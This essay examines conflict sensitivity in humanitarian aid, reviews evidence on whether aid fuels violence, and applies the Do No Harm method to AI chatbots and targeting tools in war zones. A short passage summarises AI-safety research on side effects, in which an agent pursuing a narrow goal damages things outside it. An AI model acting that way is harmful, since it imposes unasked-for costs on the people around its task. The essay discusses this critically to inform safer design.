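# What conflict-sensitive aid teaches about the side effects of AI in fragile settings

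## Conflict sensitivity, side effects and the use of AI in aid

Humanitarian and development agencies do much of their work in or near wars, and some of what they bring in has made those wars worse. Wallace (2015), in *From Principle to Practice*, describes an agency whose work on a water system was repeatedly held up because thieves took the sockets that join the pipes. Staff learned that the thieves were local fighters and that sockets of that size were ideal for homemade bombs. The agency switched to pipes of a different size, the thefts stopped and the building went on. Wallace does not name the country or the agency, so an outsider cannot check the story. The harm came from a single detail that no engineer had reason to think about, and the agency could change that detail without giving up the water system.

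A fragile setting is a place where conflict or weak institutions leave people with little protection when something goes wrong. A side effect is a change that an action causes beyond its intended result. It may be bad, like the bombs, or neutral, or good, as might happen if people from two estranged groups start talking while they queue at the new tap. Conflict sensitivity is the practice of understanding a conflict, and how one's own work affects it, in order to reduce harm and support peace. Its best-known method is Do No Harm, and aid workers often use the two names for the same thing, as Jean points out in *Reclaiming Conflict Sensitivity* (2025).

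AI systems are now used in the same places. They answer refugees' questions, coach teachers, pick out damaged buildings in satellite images and help staff decide where to send a truck. Agencies bring these answers and forecasts into a conflict, as they do food and wells. This raises the questions of whether AI can do the same kinds of indirect harm as a pipe socket, and whether the methods aid workers built for food and wells would catch it.

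### Where the method came from

After the Cold War ended, violent conflicts broke out that the major powers would neither back nor mediate. Donors asked aid agencies to take on new roles in these conflicts, and aid workers found that their aid became part of them. In 1993, by Wallace's account, a group of donors, UN bodies and international and local charities began to compare what they had seen. The Collaborative for Development Action (CDA), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran this effort, called the Local Capacities for Peace Project, under Mary Anderson. CDA's own history, *Do No Harm Project* (2004), dates the formal launch to late 1994, a few months after Anderson wrote a first paper on the negative effects of aid in conflict zones. The project asked how aid given in a war can help people disengage from the violence without making it worse.

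Between 1994 and 1996 writers studied fifteen aid projects in fourteen conflict zones, among them a food-for-work scheme for rebuilding houses in Tajikistan, the Red Cross in Burundi and a refugee-return programme in Cambodia. Each writer talked, without a fixed questionnaire, to staff, to people who received help and to people who did not, and then described the conflict, the aid and how the two affected each other. A booklet of provisional findings came out in 1996. More than 750 practitioners then tested it against their own experience, many of them in 23 workshops. Most of the workshops took place in or near conflict zones, in cities such as Monrovia, Sarajevo and Kigali, and the rest in donor countries such as Canada, Denmark and Norway. Anderson's 1999 book, *Do No Harm: How Aid Can Support Peace—Or War*, set out the lessons that survived this testing. Twelve organisations tried the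 resulting framework on real projects between 1997 and 2000. CDA no longer endorses everything in the 1996 booklet and tells trainers not to use it.

The name came from a physician at an early workshop, who said the project was like "do no harm" for aid workers. It became official in 2001, after colleagues in several countries explained that they could not join anything with "peace" in its title.

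Patterns that aid workers in Liberia, Bosnia and Guatemala all recognise are probably real, but the project is weak evidence of how common or large they are. People who had already voiced concern about aid in conflict wrote the case studies, and the project had no comparison group of similar places without aid. Planners can therefore use its findings to decide what to look for, while economists have used statistical data to study whether aid raises violence overall.

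### The method, step by step

Wallace summarises the method as a formula: context + programme = impact. A team has to describe the place and its own work separately before it can say how the work affects the place.

The team starts with the place, listing the dividers, meaning anything in a society that sets groups against each other, and the connectors, meaning anything that links people across the lines of the conflict, such as a shared market or water source. Five headings serve as prompts: systems and institutions, attitudes and actions, values and interests, experiences, and symbols and occasions. Connectors are harder to identify because they usually look like ordinary life, which outsiders notice less than violence, and because people who keep up ties across a front line may have good reason to hide them.

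Wallace's rules for listing dividers and connectors are mostly meant to prevent vagueness. A team should list "religion" as a divider only when someone can explain how people are using it to divide. A market may bring two groups together, or each group may keep to its own part of it. Land cannot go in both columns, so the team has to work out which aspect of it divides people and which connects them. Individuals and organisations stay off the lists because they can change, as when guerrillas become farmers, and a label would hide the change. The team's own agency stays off too, because staff nearly always list it as a connector and then cannot see the harm it does. Outsiders should also not invent connectors. Joint businesses between former enemies, with no history behind them, often collapse once the funding and outside attention end.

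Local staff lead the team in choosing from the long lists the four to six dividers and connectors that matter most. The team then works out how to tell whether each is getting better or worse.

Then it turns to the programme. Wallace's premise is that a whole programme is never what does the damage; some choice inside it is. Six choices cause most of the trouble:

- who benefits, which aid workers call targeting
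- what the agency provides
- whom it hires
- which partner organisations it works with and through
- how it deals with the local authorities
- how it does the work, including the timing and the manners of its staff

For each choice, the team asks why, and then asks why again, since the first answer is often "we have always done it this way" or "the donor wanted it". It then asks who or what the choice leaves out. Warning signs include recipients who all share an ethnic or religious identity, staff recruited by word of mouth, and a partner picked by the local authorities. A seemingly neutral requirement, such as a degree in a job advertisement, shuts out other groups if only one group could get into the university. Wallace adds that the deciding criterion is very often speed, because the agency has to spend its budget by a deadline.

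The third step is to examine how a programme's resource transfers affect dividers and connectors. A resource transfer is anything the programme brings into a place, including money, goods, jobs, information and software. The Do No Harm project found five patterns in these effects.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | People see the agency as favouring or slighting a group through the way it hands out resources | A new well stands where only one group is likely to use it |
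| Legitimization | The agency's resources support a political or governing authority, or people believe that they do | An authority takes credit for the aid to shore up its power |
| Market | New resources shift incomes, wages, profits and prices, so that people see new winners and losers | Landlords who rent to foreigners prosper while local people's rents rise |
| Substitution | The agency takes over work that local people or authorities used to do | A government drops a service, charities pick it up, and the savings go to its army |
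| Theft | People simply take the resources | Fighters steal pipe sockets for bombs |

Wallace says that nobody has needed to add to or change the five patterns since the project's early days, and that distribution and legitimization most often act directly on dividers and connectors. These effects can be intended. A programme to improve livelihoods, for example, is meant to have a market effect. Any of the first four patterns can also do good, such as when an agency's support strengthens a council that both sides trust.

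A fair rule for distributing aid can still look biased. After a war, the losing side has usually lost more houses and more breadwinners, so an agency that helps whoever suffered most will mainly help the losers. The winners then conclude that foreigners have taken sides and may be helping to restart the war. In some places, agencies have let a local group that both sides trust decide who gets help. That group often still sends most of the help to the losers, but people on both sides accept its reasons.

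Theft is the easiest of the five to address. A thief needs knowledge of what there is to take, something of value, an opportunity and a fair chance of getting away with it. An agency that removes any one of these makes theft much harder. Changing the pipes removed the value. A driver in Afghanistan instead kept soldiers from knowing what there was to take. The soldiers, at a checkpoint on the route, regularly took part of each load of food, so for two days the driver arrived with a truck full of soap, which greatly amused them. On the third day the truck carried food behind a front row of soap, and they waved it through.

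A programme brings in resources, but its staff also send messages by the way they behave. Wallace sorts these messages under respect, accountability, fairness and transparency. At the end of one day's Do No Harm training, held just outside a town, the organisers dropped the local staff at a bus station and drove the international staff to their doors. This implied that foreigners mattered more, though nobody had said so, and the next day's session was intense. To guard against this kind of problem, CDA's *Do No Harm Workshop Trainer’s Manual* (2016) treats a workshop as an intervention in its own right, and trainers look for possible dividers among the participants before they begin.

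In the last step, the team traces each pattern back to a detail of the programme and looks for options to change that detail. In the water system case, the pattern was theft and the detail was the size of a pipe. Teams set aside any idea, however attractive, that does not address a pattern they have identified. They check the remaining ideas against both lists, since a change that eases a divider may also weaken a connector. Wallace rejects outright the popular option of paying people to keep the peace, because it gives them a reason to keep a little violence going so that the payments continue.

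### Prediction, adaptation and the harm of doing nothing

Teams use the method in two modes. In the predictive mode, they work out before they start how each choice is likely to affect the dividers and connectors, and they keep several alternatives ready in case the situation changes. In the adaptive mode, they start work, watch the dividers and connectors, and adjust. The adaptive mode is much more common, and it shaped the later development of the method. The original diagram placed the programme in a column between the dividers and the connectors, and fieldworkers complained that they had no time to go through it rigorously. In 2009 the project drew a second diagram based on what those workers did in practice. It shows a loop in which users check whether a divider or connector has changed, identify the pattern behind the change, choose an option, act, and check again. Users repeat the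 loop at least once a week, and some do so every day. If the expected change doesn't appear, they suspect that they either listed the wrong dividers and connectors or identified the wrong pattern.

Prediction works only for patterns that somebody has seen before. Adaptation can handle surprises, but some of the harm has already happened by the time staff notice a divider getting worse.

Wallace insists that withholding help from people in need is itself a harm, and so is closing a programme because one part of it has gone wrong. Some agencies have nonetheless read "do no harm" as permission to stay away whenever harm is possible. Supporters of humanitarian resistance, a current of thought Jean describes, go further than Wallace. They count silence about a blockade or an attack on civilians as harm by omission, even though an agency that speaks out may lose access to the people it serves.

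If both courses of action would do harm, the method offers good questions but no common scale for weighing the answers. People have often told Wallace that some harm is always unavoidable. Wallace replies that none of them had tried the techniques, but this does not really answer the objection. A team could use every technique well and still have to choose between feeding a militia-controlled town and letting it go hungry.

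It is uncertain how many agencies work this way in practice. Jean, who has run more than twenty-five Do No Harm workshops, says that agencies widely endorse the principle but apply it inconsistently. In an emergency, agencies put speed ahead of analysis. They consult too little with the people they serve, and where they cannot enter a conflict zone, they rely on intermediaries whose conduct they do not control. The method also takes time to learn. CDA's manual includes a half-hour briefing for managers, but the full training with fieldwork takes seven to ten days.

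### The steps applied to an invented AI service

Suppose an agency wants to open an AI information service in a town where two groups, the hill people and the river people, fought two years ago. The service is a chatbot on a messaging app that answers questions about clinics, identity papers and food deliveries. Human moderators check its answers to harder questions.

The team's list of dividers includes the land office, which is run by river people and gave away the houses of hill families who had fled. It also includes the town's name, since each group has its own. The connectors include a clinic with nurses from both groups and a Thursday market where volunteers read public notices aloud.

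Each detail of the programme looks harmless on its own. The language model writes the river people's language well and the hill people's badly, because far more text exists in the river people's language. More river families own smartphones. The agency found its moderators through its office manager, who comes from the river side, and most of them are schoolteachers. The mayor's staff supply the list of local services.

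River families hear about each food delivery first and arrive first. The chatbot ends every answer about housing with advice to visit the land office, which hill families take as a sign that the agency accepts what the office did to them. The moderators' pay draws teachers out of the school. The volunteers at the market stop reading notices because people can ask the chatbot, so the two groups lose one of the few occasions when they heard the same news at the same time. The chat logs show who is planning to leave town and by which road, so an armed group would have good reason to steal them. Hill users notice in the chatbot's first sentence that it uses the river people's name for the town.

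None of this requires the AI system to malfunction. Every answer could be accurate.

The team can delay the launch until voice messages work equally well in both languages, hire moderators from both groups through a public notice, and print the day's most common answers for the volunteers to read out. It can also delete the chat logs every night, but checking that idea against its lists reveals a drawback, because the logs are also the evidence that would show whether hill people get worse answers. Keeping only a count of errors in each language might be a fair compromise. Cancelling the service is also risky, because a parent who hasn't heard that the clinic has moved may carry a sick child to an empty building.

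### What AI does in aid in late 2026

A shortage of money is a large part of the case for AI in aid. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026) reports that aid has shrunk by 25 per cent since 2024. Annan, who heads research and innovation at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large relief organisation, estimates that almost 260 million people need assistance, including more than 118 million forced from their homes by conflict or persecution. Clinics and schools are closing. In those conditions, it is hard to refuse anything that lowers the cost of reaching one more person. The IRC says on its website that it uses AI in 20 projects.

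Information services have the widest reach. The IRC's Signpost gives displaced people information about services and rights in nearly 30 countries and more than 25 languages, by the IRC's count. It has reached 20 million people, but only about 591,000 of them had one-to-one guidance from a moderator. AI now helps moderators draft replies, and after a pilot the IRC decided that a human would check every one. The IRC has also opened the underlying platform to other work, including child and refugee protection, resettlement and the fight against human trafficking.

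The IRC runs aprendIA, an assistant that coaches teachers over WhatsApp. It combines training material that the IRC adapts to local standards with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which tailors the replies to each teacher. Annan expects it to reach nearly a million children in Nigeria by the end of 2026 and 6.9 million by 2028, at about 20 US cents per child. These totals count pupils whose teachers use the tool and don't measure how much more the pupils learn.

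An IRC vaccination project combines targeting and logistics. War displaces whole communities, and many children never appear in a census, so the IRC wants to find them with AI and satellite images and to change delivery routes as fighting and weather shift. Annan says the tool could find 10 to 20 per cent more children and cut the cost of reaching each child by a quarter. These were still hopes in October 2026, when the first pilots were about to start in Somalia. The IRC is also testing ways to flag malnourished children who drop out of treatment, and to use rainfall and displacement to forecast surges in cases.

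*Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), a news agency report published by Geo News, describes similar tools that UN agencies showed at a summit in Geneva in July 2026. A UN initiative called Disha, which works with companies such as Google and McKinsey, uses anonymised mobile phone data to estimate where people are fleeing during a disaster. It also compares satellite images from before and after an earthquake to map the damage. The UN refugee agency has an assistant for lawyers who represent refugees. The World Food Programme, after losing a number of drivers, is preparing an amphibious truck that an operator can steer from a safe distance over the last and most dangerous stretch. Its first field trial will be in Uganda in 2028. Armin Wedler, who coordinates the German side of the truck project, said full autonomy was possible but that no algorithm could safely handle a hungry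 crowd surrounding a vehicle.

Local groups use AI too, sometimes for purposes that no donor planned. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are volunteer networks that organise food, water, health care and evacuations through WhatsApp groups, and they have helped more than 11.5 million people since the civil war began in 2023. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that these volunteers now rely on AI to access international resources. This side effect may well be good if it lets people without practice in the donors' language and forms compete with large foreign charities for money.

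Agencies adopted most of these tools to save money or reach people faster, and the staff who buy and run technology have seldom learned to look for dividers. Jean argues that conflict sensitivity should cover every operational choice, including an agency's policies on AI. Yet most support staff, in departments such as procurement, logistics, finance and security, get no training in it. Only one of Jean's workshops, in Kyiv in March 2016, included both operational and programme staff.

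### Side effects as AI researchers define them

AI researchers have also studied side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes an agent whose designer gives it a goal that covers only one part of its environment. The agent gains nothing by leaving the rest alone and may damage it while pursuing the goal. For example, a robot told to move a box may knock over a vase in its path. Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects are a proxy for externalities, the costs that fall on others, which are what people really care about, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Much later research has looked for an impact penalty, a term that lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its environment.

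The water engineers fit that description well, since their goal covered pipes and taps but not bombs. The word "everyone" is harder to apply in a town with two hostile groups, where one side often resents the very change that the other welcomes. Nobody can tell which changes count as harm without asking both sides.

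## Does aid increase violence? The statistical evidence

The Do No Harm case studies cannot show whether aid raises violence on average, so economists have turned to statistics. Comparing countries that receive a lot of aid with countries that receive little doesn't work, because donors do not hand out aid at random. They send food where a war has ruined the harvest, which makes aid look like a cause of war. They also pull out of places that have become too dangerous for their staff, so aid can seem to reduce violence. A political or economic crisis can bring on both fighting and aid. Nobody knows in advance which of these distortions is the largest.

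Researchers therefore look for cases where one place received more aid than another for reasons unrelated to how violent either place was. They have found cases where aid depended on American wheat harvests, a cut-off in a poverty ranking or a lottery among villages.

### American wheat and foreign wars

*US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) is the best-known attempt. It covers 125 countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, from 1971 to 2006, and relies on a link between US wheat harvests and food aid. To hold up the price of wheat, the US government bought it from farmers at a set price. After a good harvest it had a surplus, much of which it shipped abroad as food aid the following year. Weather in the United States therefore affected how much wheat arrived in Bangladesh, and it is hard to see how else it would affect a civil war there.

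A good harvest matters more to some countries than to others. Bangladesh, Haiti and Honduras received US food aid in every one of the 36 years, and Argentina never did. Nunn and Qian multiplied the previous year's US harvest by the share of years in which a country received any US food aid, and used the result to predict how much aid the country would get. Economists call a predictor of this sort an instrument. The method has two steps:

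- aid = α × (last year's US harvest × the country's regularity as a recipient) + controls
- civil conflict = β × predicted aid + controls

The civil conflict variable equals one in any year when fighting between a government and an internal armed group killed at least 25 people in battle, and zero otherwise. The controls account for permanent differences between countries, anything that affects a whole region in the same year, and the weather in the recipient country, among other things. The analysis then compares regular and irregular recipients. If food aid increases conflict, conflict should rise more among the regular recipients after a large American harvest.

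Nunn and Qian found that US wheat aid increased civil conflict. When the US wheat harvest grew by a million tonnes, a country that received aid every year got about 3,580 tonnes more wheat the next year than a country that never received any. Its chance of being in a civil conflict also rose by 0.91 percentage points more than the other country's. Dividing 0.91 by 3.58 gives β, the estimated effect of aid, which is an increase of 0.25 percentage points in the chance of conflict for every additional 1,000 tonnes of wheat.

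The average country in the data received about 27,600 tonnes of wheat a year and had a 17.6 per cent chance of being in a civil conflict. Ten per cent more wheat would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Sending the average amount to a country that previously received none would raise it by seven points, a large increase for $7.6 million worth of wheat. The simple correlation between food aid and conflict in the same data is close to zero, so the finding depends entirely on the instrument.

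Food aid had no clear effect on whether new civil conflicts began, but it seemed to make existing ones last longer. In a typical year 18.5 per cent of ongoing conflicts ended, and Nunn and Qian's estimates imply that an average shipment cut this by one to two percentage points. They call the evidence strong, although only one of their three estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They also found signs that the harm was confined to countries with a recent history of civil conflict. This pattern makes sense if armed groups live partly off stolen food, since a group must already exist before stolen food can sustain it.

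To test their result, Nunn and Qian repeated the analysis with ten crops that the United States grows in large quantities but never shipped as food aid, such as oranges, lettuce and peaches, and found no such link with conflict. They also checked whether American wheat was displacing other aid that might have prevented conflict, and found no sign of it.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to food aid that rises and falls with the American harvest. Wheat sent because the United States has a surplus may go to different places, and have different effects there, than wheat sent because people are starving.

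### The objection from shared trends

American wheat harvests and civil conflict both peaked in the 1980s and 1990s, and the rise in conflict was much larger among regular recipients of US food aid than among irregular ones. Christian and Barrett (2017), in *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, argue that this coincidence could have produced Nunn and Qian's whole result.

Nunn and Qian's argument relies on the harvest varying unpredictably, so that each year is like a fresh experiment. If the good harvests mostly come in one long run, 36 years of data amount to far fewer than 36 experiments. Two things that each rise and fall once over the same period will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Controlling for the year does not solve this, because it removes only what regular and irregular recipients have in common, and the regular recipients had their own trend. The United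 States deliberately sends food to countries in conflict, which helps explain why the regular recipients were the ones caught up in a violent couple of decades.

Christian and Barrett looked at each decade separately and found that, among regular recipients, large harvests coincided with more conflict in the 1970s and possibly the 2000s, but not in the 1980s or 1990s. Congress began to loosen the link between harvests and government purchases in 1985 and formally cut it in 1996, so the effect Nunn and Qian report should be strongest before 1985 and fade after 1996. But the estimates for those two periods are statistically indistinguishable, and the estimate for the years in between is negative, though not statistically significant.

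Christian and Barrett then randomly reassigned each year's shipments of American wheat among the countries that had received any that year. In 1971, for example, there were 60 such countries, and Nepal might be assigned the 800 tonnes that went to Swaziland instead of its own 2,100. They ran Nunn and Qian's analysis on the shuffled data and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. Swaziland's wheat cannot have caused a war in Nepal, so they expected the estimates to shrink towards zero if the original effect was genuine. Most of the estimates were larger than the original.

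This test is weaker than it looks, because a genuine effect would not have shrunk towards zero either. Nunn and Qian's estimate is 0.91, which measures how conflict varies with harvests, divided by 3.58, which measures how aid shipments vary with harvests. Shuffling the shipments changes neither the harvests nor the wars, so only the 3.58 can change. If the shuffled shipments follow the harvest less closely than the real ones did, that number falls and the estimate rises, whether or not aid causes war.

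In another test, which is harder to dismiss, Christian and Barrett replaced the wheat harvest with worldwide sales of audio cassettes, which also rose and then fell over these years. The estimated effect on conflict was nearly the same. When they included both, the effect of cassettes remained and that of the wheat harvest almost disappeared. This suggests that the original result came from the long rise and fall, not from yearly changes in the harvest, although anyone who searches long enough can find a chance correlation. Nunn and Qian's test with oranges and lettuce could have revealed the problem only if those crops had followed the same rise and fall. Christian and Barrett also created artificial data with similar trends in which food aid prevented conflict, and the method still gave the result that aid caused it.

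### Where the dispute stands

Chu, Henderson and Wang (2017) supported Nunn and Qian's finding in *The Robust Relationship Between US Food Aid and Civil Conflict (replication data)*. They reproduced the original results, then re-estimated them with a more flexible model that does not assume a particular shape for the relationship between aid and conflict. The simpler model held up, and they concluded that the finding was robust. However, their check does not rule out a coincidental shared trend, because a flexible curve fitted to two series with such a trend will still show a relationship between them.

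Christian and Barrett (2024) make a more general form of the objection in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, published in The Economic Journal, which covers studies of economic growth and conflict as well as food aid. In a draft of the paper, they correct for the trends by analysing the change from one year to the next. Depending on the details, this either overturns Nunn and Qian's result or makes it very imprecise.

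Christian and Barrett have the stronger argument. They show that Nunn and Qian's method could have produced the same numbers even if food aid had no effect on conflict or reduced it. This doesn't prove that food aid is harmless, but it leaves the claim that food aid prolongs wars plausible and unproven, and the 0.25 percentage point figure is not an established fact. Studies of foreign aid as a whole don't settle the matter. Nunn and Qian cite one that found no effect on conflict and another that found a reduction.

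### Two programmes in the Philippines

Studies within one country avoid some of these problems because they can compare neighbouring places in the same year. Two of the most useful come from the Philippines, where the communist New People's Army and several smaller groups have fought the government for decades. The same three researchers wrote both studies and reached opposite conclusions.

The first programme, KALAHI-CIDSS, was the country's largest development programme between 2003 and 2008, with a $180 million budget financed by the World Bank. Each village in a participating municipality received about $6,000 a round, usually for three rounds, to build small infrastructure projects. Villagers drafted proposals at public meetings and elected representatives to decide which ones to fund. Aid workers call this approach community-driven development. It is popular in countries at war because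 it is supposed to strengthen local government as well as build infrastructure.

Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province was eligible. A municipality just inside the cutoff is hardly poorer than one just outside it, so the two should be about equally violent unless the programme makes a difference. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) compared municipalities on either side of the cutoff, using the Philippine armed forces' records of more than 21,000 incidents.

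Before the programme, the two groups had almost exactly the same number of casualties. During it, the barely eligible municipalities suffered between 0.07 and 0.11 more casualties a month than the barely ineligible ones. That is roughly a doubling, since the average was 0.08. If the effect had been the same in all 184 participating municipalities, the programme would have caused between 470 and 720 additional casualties in three years. This total is rough, because the poorest municipalities, far from the eligibility line, had fewer casualties, and the effect there may have been smaller.

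Most of the additional violence occurred during the six months of preparation, before there was any money to steal. Officials were still explaining the programme to residents, and municipalities had not yet decided whether to join. There were between 0.25 and 0.39 additional casualties a month in this period, and a fifth to a tenth as many once the programme had officially started. Insurgents started most of the additional incidents, and soldiers and other government forces suffered most of the casualties.

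Crost and colleagues considered two explanations. Insurgents might have wanted the money, or they might have wanted to stop a programme that would make the government popular. The timing fits sabotage better, and violence by ordinary criminal gangs, which would also have wanted the money, did not increase. Sabotage also worked to some extent, since several municipalities pulled out or were dropped for security reasons during the preparation. But insurgents could also have attacked early to frighten officials into paying them off later, and the data cannot rule this out. In the published version, Crost, Johnston and Felter (2014) favour the sabotage explanation.

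This finding is also contested. Arcand and colleagues, working from newspaper reports, found that the same programme reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. Crost and colleagues reply that newspapers miss many incidents and locate them less precisely. The army's records have their own weakness, since one side in the war wrote them, but an army has good reason to count its own casualties correctly.

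The second programme, Pantawid Pamilya, gives cash to poor families with children, provided the children go to school and get vaccinated. A family received the equivalent of about $200 to $370 a year, a large sum for households below the poverty line. The World Bank had arranged an experiment in which a lottery divided 130 villages into two groups of 65. One group began receiving cash in 2009 and the other in 2011. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, compared violence in the two groups during that gap.

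The villages that received cash had substantially fewer conflict-related incidents. Another version of the study, *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence*, reports this decrease for the programme's first nine months, so it is not clear how long the decrease lasted.

Incidents can fall in a village because insurgents control it completely and the army no longer goes there, and cash that insurgents can tax might help them gain that control. Crost and colleagues therefore also checked the army's ratings of insurgent influence in each village, on a four-step scale from none to "infiltrated". Influence fell in the villages that received cash. Violence fell in nearby villages as well, perhaps because the insurgents found fewer recruits.

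### What might explain the difference

Crost and colleagues think the main difference is what each programme gave insurgents to attack. A community project has public meetings, a building site and a finished structure, and officials announce it months ahead. Cash mostly went into bank accounts by electronic transfer, so there was no meeting or building site to attack. Like the community projects, food aid gives insurgents a target, because trucks have to carry it along known roads.

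The same government department ran both programmes and the World Bank helped pay for both, so neither who ran them nor who funded them can explain the difference in violence. It is also hard to argue that insurgents attacked one programme and ignored the other because only the first helped the government, since cash from the state can win the government support too.

The visibility explanation is still a guess, though a good one. Nobody randomly assigned villages to visible or invisible aid. The two studies cover different places and mostly different years, and one counts casualties while the other counts incidents. The cash experiment took place in four provinces that planners chose to represent the country's main island groups, and these were not the most violent. Cash may also lose its advantage where armed groups can easily find out who has been paid. *Cash and Conflict*, Premand and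 Rohner's study of a government cash programme in Niger, points out that cash can be looted and that expanding a state programme may attract attacks meant to undermine the state.

Results from other wars suggest the surroundings also matter. In Iraq, Berman and colleagues found that small reconstruction projects the US Army paid for reduced violence under certain conditions. Crost and colleagues suggest that these projects were too small and quick for insurgents to anticipate, and that soldiers were nearby to protect them. In Afghanistan, Beath and colleagues ran an experiment with a village programme much like KALAHI-CIDSS. The programme increased support for the government, which insurgents are supposed to fear, but had no measurable effect on their attacks.

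The rest of the literature does not settle the question. Zürcher (2017) identified 9,413 relevant studies in a systematic review of development aid and violence. According to Christian and Barrett, only 19 of them had a design that could plausibly separate cause from correlation, and most of those relied on comparisons within a single country. Five followed several countries over time, and Christian and Barrett's objection shows how easily such studies can go wrong. This leaves very few good studies to cover the many kinds of aid and war.

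### What happens when aid stops

The studies above give little support for the idea that cutting aid would bring peace. Nunn and Qian assume that a fall in food aid has the opposite effect of an equal rise, so their estimate, if correct, would mean that a poor American harvest shortens wars. But a poor harvest reduces shipments for a year and leaves the warehouses, staff and contracts in place. In the Philippines, Crost and colleagues found no difference in violence between eligible and ineligible municipalities after the community programme had finished. That programme was worth about 15 per cent of a municipality's annual budget, and its end was planned and expected by everybody.

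The US aid cuts that began in 2025 are a different kind of event because they were sudden. Clinics close and wages end all at once, and families who relied on food rations have to replace them. Some may move, and some young men may join a militia for the pay. But an armed group that lived off aid convoys also loses income. Researchers could in principle learn a great deal from the cuts, because the US government made them for reasons that had little to do with conditions in any particular district.

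The countries that stood to lose the most aid were often those with the greatest needs, and many were already getting more violent. A rise in fighting after the cuts would therefore not by itself show that the cuts caused it. A more convincing study would compare districts that relied on American money with similar districts in the same country that relied on other donors, and would check that violence had followed parallel trends in both groups for several years before the cuts.

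### What follows for a new kind of assistance

We cannot predict whether AI assistance will make a conflict better or worse from the average effect of aid. There is no reliable average, and the Philippine results suggest that one would be of little use anyway, because the same department seems to have increased violence with one programme and reduced it with another.

An agency can check any programme for the details that seem to have mattered there: whether an armed group knows about it in advance and has time to stop it, whether there is something to attack, and who will get the credit if it succeeds. A chatbot that people use privately on their own phones has some of the advantages of an electronic transfer. The same software loses most of them if the agency launches it with a ceremony in the town hall, signs people up at public meetings over six months and puts the ministry's logo on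 every message.

Where a service is tested matters just as much. Most pilots take place where it is safe to send staff, and a service that causes no trouble in a quiet province may still cause trouble in a contested one.

A pilot is also unlikely to reveal an effect on violence, even a large one. Municipalities near the Philippine eligibility line had about 0.08 casualties a month, so ten of them would have around five in a six-month pilot. If an AI service doubled the violence, there would be about ten, but a single bad ambush could also add five. Because casualty figures are unlikely to show an effect in time, an agency has to watch for earlier signs, such as threats against staff or one group's growing belief that the service belongs to the other side. If it later expands the service district by district, it can draw lots for the order, as the World Bank did with the cash. Drawing lots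 takes little extra effort, and with enough districts it might eventually show whether the service affects violence.

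## Choosing who receives help: unequal distribution and targeting algorithms

A lottery can settle which district gets a programme first, but an agency that can't help everyone in a district still has to choose among households. It usually does so with a rule, such as helping the displaced, the landless, or families below some level of income. These rules don't mention religion or ethnicity, but Wallace notes that the criteria "often match with local identity groups". When they do, most of the help goes to one side. Everyone in town can see who carries food home, but few people know the rule, and those who learn of it may suspect that the agency chose it to favour that side.

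Aid that goes mostly to a war's losers at least follows need, but settled farmers tend to get more than nomads simply because they are easier to reach. Farmers live close together and keep to a seasonal routine, so staff can gather them for a meeting, and agencies can offer them thousands of techniques for improving crops. Nomads move around, so an agency in a hurry ends up working with the farmers without deciding to exclude anyone. Where the two groups already compete for water, aid that promotes a farming method needing more irrigation both leaves out the nomads and harms them.

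Wallace traces most of these cases to ignorance. Agencies often do not know which groups live in the area, and they assume that a policy on equal treatment will ensure fairness. A flood in a country at war can cause the same problem when donors move money towards the flood victims, leaving a smaller share for groups whose needs are older but equally severe.

### Does unequal aid provoke hostility?

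Lebanon offers a good test. The country of 4.5 million people took in more than a million Syrians, most of whom lived in Lebanese towns. In the winter of 2013–14, the UN refugee agency gave cash only to refugee households living at an altitude of 500 metres or more. Lehmann and Masterson (2020), in *Does Aid Reduce Anti-refugee Violence?*, compared more than 1,300 refugee households between 450 and 550 metres, much as Crost and colleagues compared Philippine municipalities on either side of a poverty cutoff. They asked the refugees whether Lebanese people in the community had attacked or verbally abused them in the previous six months.

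The cash appears to have reduced physical violence by 2.7 percentage points and verbal abuse by 7.5 points, but these drops are suspiciously large. Only about 1 per cent of households reported physical violence and about 5 per cent verbal abuse. If half of the households received the cash, it would have had to end most of the hostility that recipients faced. The safer conclusion is only that the cash did not increase hostility.

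Seventeen per cent of respondents blamed resentment of aid for the violence, but 56 per cent blamed economic causes, such as the belief that refugees took jobs or pushed up prices. The cash may have eased these economic tensions. Recipients spent it in local shops and shared some with Lebanese neighbours. They also had less contact with people who might attack them. Local prices did not rise, although Lehmann and Masterson warn that they could elsewhere.

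Kakuma, a camp of about 300,000 refugees in Kenya, is a counterexample. Until August 2025 everyone there received the same food ration. Then the World Food Programme (WFP), short of money, sorted households into four categories of vulnerability. Category 1, which included single mothers, new arrivals and people with disabilities, got 40 per cent of a full ration, worth $8 a person each month. Category 2 got half as much. Categories 3 and 4, about a third of the camp, got nothing. Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck (2025) interviewed refugees in every category for *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid When Everyone's Hungry* and found nobody who supported the system. They report rising tension and protests in which the police killed at least two people.

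These interviews cannot show how much of the anger was about the categories and how much was about the cuts, because the two came at the same time. In its August brief on Kenya, WFP (2025) blames the cuts and dates one violent demonstration to 28 July, before the unequal rations began.

WFP could have divided the same money equally. Category 1 makes up about 29 per cent of Kakuma's households, according to the development magazine D+C, so an equal split would have given everyone a little under $4 a month. Category 2 households would have received about the same as before. Category 1 households would have lost half their ration, and the third of the camp that received nothing would have had some food. Bakewell and colleagues favour equal shares because nearly everyone in Kakuma is poor, so little food would go to people who don't need it, while a wrong label can leave a family with nothing.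 That argument would be weaker in a town with a sizeable middle class.

The two cases differ in ways that may explain the results. The Lebanese cash was new money, and refugees could share it with the people most likely to resent it. In Kakuma, WFP took food away from people who had counted on it. Neighbours there had long helped each other through bad months, but now they had little to spare, and anyone who shared food risked revealing which category they were in.

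### How a targeting algorithm works

Sorting people by need takes information that agencies rarely have. According to WFP's May 2025 brief, Kenya's government registered 138,056 refugee households in a national database before the new rations began, but few emergencies leave time for that. Tax records don't help, because most people in poor countries work informally or grow their own food.

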